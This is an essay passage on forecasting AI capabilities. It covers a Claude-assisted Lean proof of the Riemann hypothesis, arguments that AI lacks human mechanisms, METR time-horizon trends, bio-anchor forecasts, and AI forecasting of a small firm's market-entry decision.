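Mathematicians have tried since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number below which the primes are counted.

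On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof that he had found with Claude. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. A version posted on 25 November had only 76,000 lines, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that it also passed his computer checks.

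Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, though he says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore a joint achievement, and it doesn't show that Claude could have chosen the direction alone. People had also posed the problem and developed the mathematics around it. Felin and Holweg consider formulating a problem a higher ability than solving one, and this case doesn't refute that part of their claim.

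It does refute their claim that language models can't produce new knowledge except by fluke. If each line of the shorter version had a 99.9% chance of being correct and a single wrong line would ruin the proof, the chance of getting all 76,000 right without correction would be about 1 in 10^33. Work of this length requires some way to find mistakes and recover from them.

Claude reasons in written text, so this success isn't evidence that computation without words can succeed. But although a reader can trace which results in the finished proof depend on which others, and so see that the argument contains long chains of steps, they can't tell whether Claude considered one idea at a time or pursued many together while searching for the proof.

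Claude and Alpöge could also use Lean to check quickly whether a step was valid, and a failed attempt used up little more than computing time. Strategists rarely have these advantages. The small firm learns how its plan turned out only months after it enters the market, and it never finds out for certain what it would have earned by staying out or starting with one town.

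## What the question implies for forecasts of AI capabilities

Many people have predicted that AI would stay bad at some task because it lacks a part of human thinking. Such a prediction can be right only if the task needs that part. The four views of strategic cognition disagree about which parts of human thinking strategic tasks need.

### From a missing mechanism to a missing ability

The reasoning behind these predictions usually has three premises:

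1. People do task T with mechanism M.
2. Any system needs M to do T.
3. This AI lacks M.

If all three are true, the AI can't do T. For instance, someone might argue that a language model can't plan a market entry because it only produces the next word, while people imagine a plan, judge it and drop it if it looks bad. To predict when AI will be able to do T, a forecaster also has to estimate how long developers will take to supply M.

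| View | What M is | Does every system need it? | Do today's AI systems lack it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herd and colleagues | Considering one settled candidate at a time | Yes, for complex decisions in new situations | Partly, but developers can add it |
| Liu and colleagues | A long chain of serial steps | Yes, for inherently serial problems | A single forward pass does, but written reasoning supplies it |
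| Search and amortised computation | Human-style deliberation | No | Often, but it doesn't matter |
| Convergence on human reasoning | A common core of general problem-solving | Yes | Sripada sees much that is human-like already; Ruthenis saw no such core in the models of 2023 |

Experiments on people can show how they do a task, and tests of an AI can show what it lacks, but neither can show that every possible system must do the task the way people do. One working counterexample, such as Deep Blue in chess, is enough to refute that claim.

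The argument also fails if the meaning of M changes partway through. Strategists surely need M if it means the ability to notice a bad idea, but a model that writes a plan, finds a flaw and writes another has some of that ability. M could instead mean a separate circuit for rejecting plans. Language models lack such a circuit, but nobody has shown that planning requires one.

### Errors that multiply

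At a debate in New York in March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that in five years nobody in their right mind would use models that write one token at a time. He argued that such models can't plan an answer before they start, so their mistakes pile up. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

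(1 − e)^n.

The formula assumes that mistakes are never corrected. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and each has a 1% chance of error. Without corrections, a model succeeds 37% of the time. If it finds and repairs 95% of its errors, it succeeds 95% of the time. Since 2024, developers have trained models to check and revise their work.

LeCun's argument about errors has failed, because the leading models of December 2026 still write token by token, and one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. His prediction still has until March 2028 to come true, and looped or diffusion models could yet displace token-by-token models.

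### Adding the missing parts

In April 2023, Seth Herd, the lead author of the 2021 brain model, also compared language models with people and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. He likened a model to a person with excellent automatic language but no executive function (the ability to direct one's own thinking) and no episodic memory (memory of particular events). He expected large gains from adding both, because each would improve the other. A remembered episode can suggest a strategy, and executive function can select the relevant episodes.

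Herd thought developers could do this with fairly simple programs wrapped around an existing model. AutoGPT, which had just appeared, had GPT-4 divide a goal into smaller ones, work on each and judge whether it had succeeded. He expected no long delays, though he gave no dates and accepted that the approach might fall short of expectations.

AI agents were disappointing at first. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops, and in early 2025 some programmers still found agents worse than useless. A year later, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Memory also mattered a great deal, since GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it couldn't keep its earlier work.

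Herd was right about which abilities would help but only partly right about where they would come from, because much of the improvement came from training the models themselves to plan and check. His success is also weak evidence for his theory of the brain. An agent can keep notes and review its plans without settling on anything, and Herd himself wrote that these systems could make decisions surprisingly well without brain-like mechanisms.

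### The missing "thought assessor"

An essay published in February 2025 divided intelligence into generating thoughts and assessing them. It argued that language models had become superhuman at the first but had no specialised part for the second. A model could make up for this by writing out steps and checking them, but the essay's guess was that the best models could manage only about four dependent steps. It concluded that an AI that could outdo ten years of a smart person's thinking was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps fifteen.

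One of the author's tests was a short puzzle about seven cards. In early 2023, GPT-4 guessed wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out its reasoning but still usually failed. A DeepSeek model later checked its attempts and tried again. It found the key idea several times but still submitted a wrong answer.

From such examples, the author expected models to gain perhaps one more reliable step at regular intervals. A critic instead projected that the length of software tasks models could handle would start at about an hour and double every four to six months. That would put it between 11 and 38 hours by November 2026, and the measured figure was 27 hours.

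The ten-year forecast runs until 2035, but the expected pace was too slow. It is hard to get from four steps to a 76,000-line proof by adding a step every few months, even if many of the lines don't depend on one another.

The author also expected models to do badly on problems whose answers are hard to judge, such as those in philosophy. This prediction has held up much better. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two recent tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In one, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the other, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

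### A different algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that language models will not scale to superintelligence, but that a more brain-like learning algorithm, which nobody has yet found, could. His main reason is that he doubts language models could have developed humanity's ideas from nothing, as people did. People build new ideas on earlier ones. A child, for example, learns addition, then multiplication, then the rules connecting them, then more abstract arithmetic. Language models received these ideas ready-made in their training text.

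Nobody can check this forecast yet, because no one has built a superintelligence by either route. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts somewhat against the forecast, since the work went beyond anything in the training text. But the proof started from a century and a half of human mathematics, and a mathematician guided much of the work. A better test would be to let models work in a new field for years, without people choosing which of their ideas to keep, and see whether later ideas build on earlier ones.

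Even if Byrnes is right, superintelligence could arrive soon. Language models that can't become superintelligent might still help researchers find the algorithm that can.

### The brain as a yardstick

Some forecasters use the brain only to estimate how much computation AI will need. The best-known example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. The blogger Scott Alexander explains her method in *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain performs, then how much it would take to train a neural network that performs as much. She allowed for better algorithms and worked out when somebody could afford the training. Because she was uncertain how much computation the training would take, she averaged several estimates, including one based on all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. Her central forecast for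 AI as capable as people fell in the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks at why that date now seems too late. Cotra expected effective compute (the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, whose efficiency rose by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%.

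Alexander puts the distance to cover at about twelve factors of ten. At 3.6-fold a year that takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold about 12. Starting from 2020, the correction alone moves the date from about 2042 to about 2032. (Cotra's full model is more complicated. Correcting the inputs of a later version of it gives 2030.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that a brain and a machine of another design use computation so differently that we can infer little about the needs of one from the needs of the other. He also expected researchers to find a better method long before the 2050s. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but says no new paradigm had appeared by February 2026. Progress came from scaling up the existing one and making it more efficient.

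The arrival of human-level AI around 2030 wouldn't quite settle the dispute, because the brain may have been a good yardstick, or several wrong guesses may have averaged out to about the right date. Counting operations also ignores their order. Two machines can each perform a million billion operations a second, one in chains of a hundred dependent steps and the other in chains of a billion. If Liu and colleagues are right, the two machines will be good at different things.

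### Forecasts from trends

Other forecasters measure what AI can do and extrapolate the trend. METR measures each model's time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It times people on the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold each year and reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

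The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, though, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so an error that large would shift a forecast of when models will reach a given length by only that much.

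Most trend forecasts have still been too low. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own from August 2025, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Measure | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
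| METR horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026, apparently on track |
| Annual revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd and most others correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on employment or economic output by now.

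Todd attributes his misses to assuming a pace halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. But his worst miss more closely resembled the inference from a missing mechanism. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027, partly because he thought finding new insights might be much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were further off, with a median estimate of about 2054.

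The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects advanced AI much sooner than it did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave even odds of reaching the first milestone before 2029.

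METR's study of Anthropic changed their minds most. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused about 80% of the speed-up. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

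Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast with several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These methods rely heavily on the same few measurements from inside Anthropic, so their agreement supports the forecast less than it seems to. Under their earlier model, the current speed-up had less than a 4% chance, even with the most aggressive settings. That model was too cautious, but a model that missed so badly may be wrong again in either direction.

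### What the trends leave out

A trend line doesn't show what is causing progress, so it can't show when that cause will stop producing gains. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links the faster progress since 2024 to the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of steps. Nothing in the earlier trend pointed to this change. Someone who knew that a model's forward pass has limited depth, and that writing out steps gets around this limit, had at least a reason to expect large gains from such training.

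Knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, used a large share of computing budgets. The argument is sensible, but METR's November figure still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent gain to tools such as code interpreters and programs that verify a model's work. If so, horizons may grow quickly where such tools exist and slowly elsewhere.

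METR's original tasks also leave out much of what makes a decision strategic. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. The small firm's situation is the opposite on all four points.

Forecasters also have to decide what length of task matters, and no trend determines this. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure progress towards an AI that could replace a company's programmers. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the task length he thought this would require from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. If the length of task that AIs can complete doubles every four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

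Records of real work suggest shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October 2026, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that at 80% success, the horizon is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR timed capable outsiders, while an expert who knows a company's systems may finish a task up to ten times faster. But Naam also finds that the horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest, which a constant difference in human speed can't explain.

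### What architecture can still predict

Knowing how a system computes rarely shows that it cannot do a task. This knowledge is more useful for predicting what will make the system better at the task and what resources that will take.

| Task | Gain from more copies | Gain from faster steps |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for one clause in 10,000 contracts | Large | Small |
| Tracing a fault when each test depends on the last | Small | Large |
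| Finding a proof that a computer can check | Large, for trying different approaches | Large, within each approach |
| Setting prices against a rival that replies once a week | Small | Small |

How long an answer takes depends on the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. If a problem needs a million tokens of sequential reasoning and a model writes 100 a second, the answer takes almost three hours, whether a company runs one copy or a thousand. For jobs that are only partly sequential, Amdahl's law gives the limit on how much running steps in parallel can speed them up.

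Running more copies of an AI system, like making repeated attempts at a game, helps only if someone can recognise the best result. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that people must work hard to fix. In that case, making three attempts may only triple the checking.

The same consideration helps predict where abilities will be uneven. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right, so models should be strongest on such tasks and weaker where success is vague or takes years to show. OpenAI's results are uneven, but they fit this explanation only loosely. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run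 finished models. Code is easier to test than most work, so something else must also matter, such as how much an agent needs to know about the company's own systems.

Costs can rise steeply with difficulty. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved many times. People had needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain. At that rate, $10,000 would buy about 4%, but the two best models achieved about 1% and 1.5% with budgets of up to $10,000. AI was cheaper than people only for budgets below about $3,300 at best, though newer models may have raised that figure. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at list prices, in October 2026.

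### Forecasting the rival's response

The small firm should enter the market if the chance of a price war is below two thirds. People were recently confident that AI would be bad at estimating that chance.

In 2025, the forecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future judged that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. One reason to think so was that models lack the feel for how things usually go that people get from experience. In the newsletter's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, from August 2026, he still thinks models' judgement is generally worse than people's, but he thinks this matters less than he did. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI can do the analysis, completing in half an hour research that would take him a week.

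The results support him. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters, on a scale where zero means they are level. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −0.26 in summer 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that AI took first, second and fifth place in another contest that ended in September.

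More copies would help the firm gather evidence. One agent could look for similar market entries while others read the rival's accounts and its managers' public statements. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a system that works like this. When asked whether colds would become half as common by 2040, it started three subagents, read 16 websites within two minutes, and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes.

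More copies of an AI help less with weighing the evidence. Wilson found that a team of all 274 AI forecasters scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten, so adding the weaker forecasters lowered the team's score.

The weighing itself takes only a few dependent steps, so faster steps would save little time. Suppose the agents find 30 similar entries, of which 12 led to price wars, so the odds of a price war are 2 to 3. If rivals who end up fighting are three times as likely as the others to have shops in many other towns, as this one does, the odds become 6 to 3. That is a two-thirds chance, at which entering and staying out are worth the same. A slightly different choice of which past cases count as similar would tip the decision either way, so human judgement may still be worth paying for in making that choice.

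Developers can improve such a system quickly by giving it only the data available before some past event, comparing its forecast with the outcome, and running it again with different instructions. A person can't forget what happened and try again. But this works only if there are plenty of past cases, and a firm may find few past cases involving rivals like its own.

The rival can also react to the forecast. If it expects the firm to stay out whenever a price war looks likely, it has a reason to make threats that make one seem more likely, and it may be using the same AI to decide which threats would work. Forecasting contests include few questions where this can happen, so AI's record in them is weaker evidence of how well it forecasts negotiations and price wars than of how well it forecasts elections.

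The firm could have its estimate within minutes. It could also enter one town and watch how the rival actually behaves, but that would take months no matter who did the planning.
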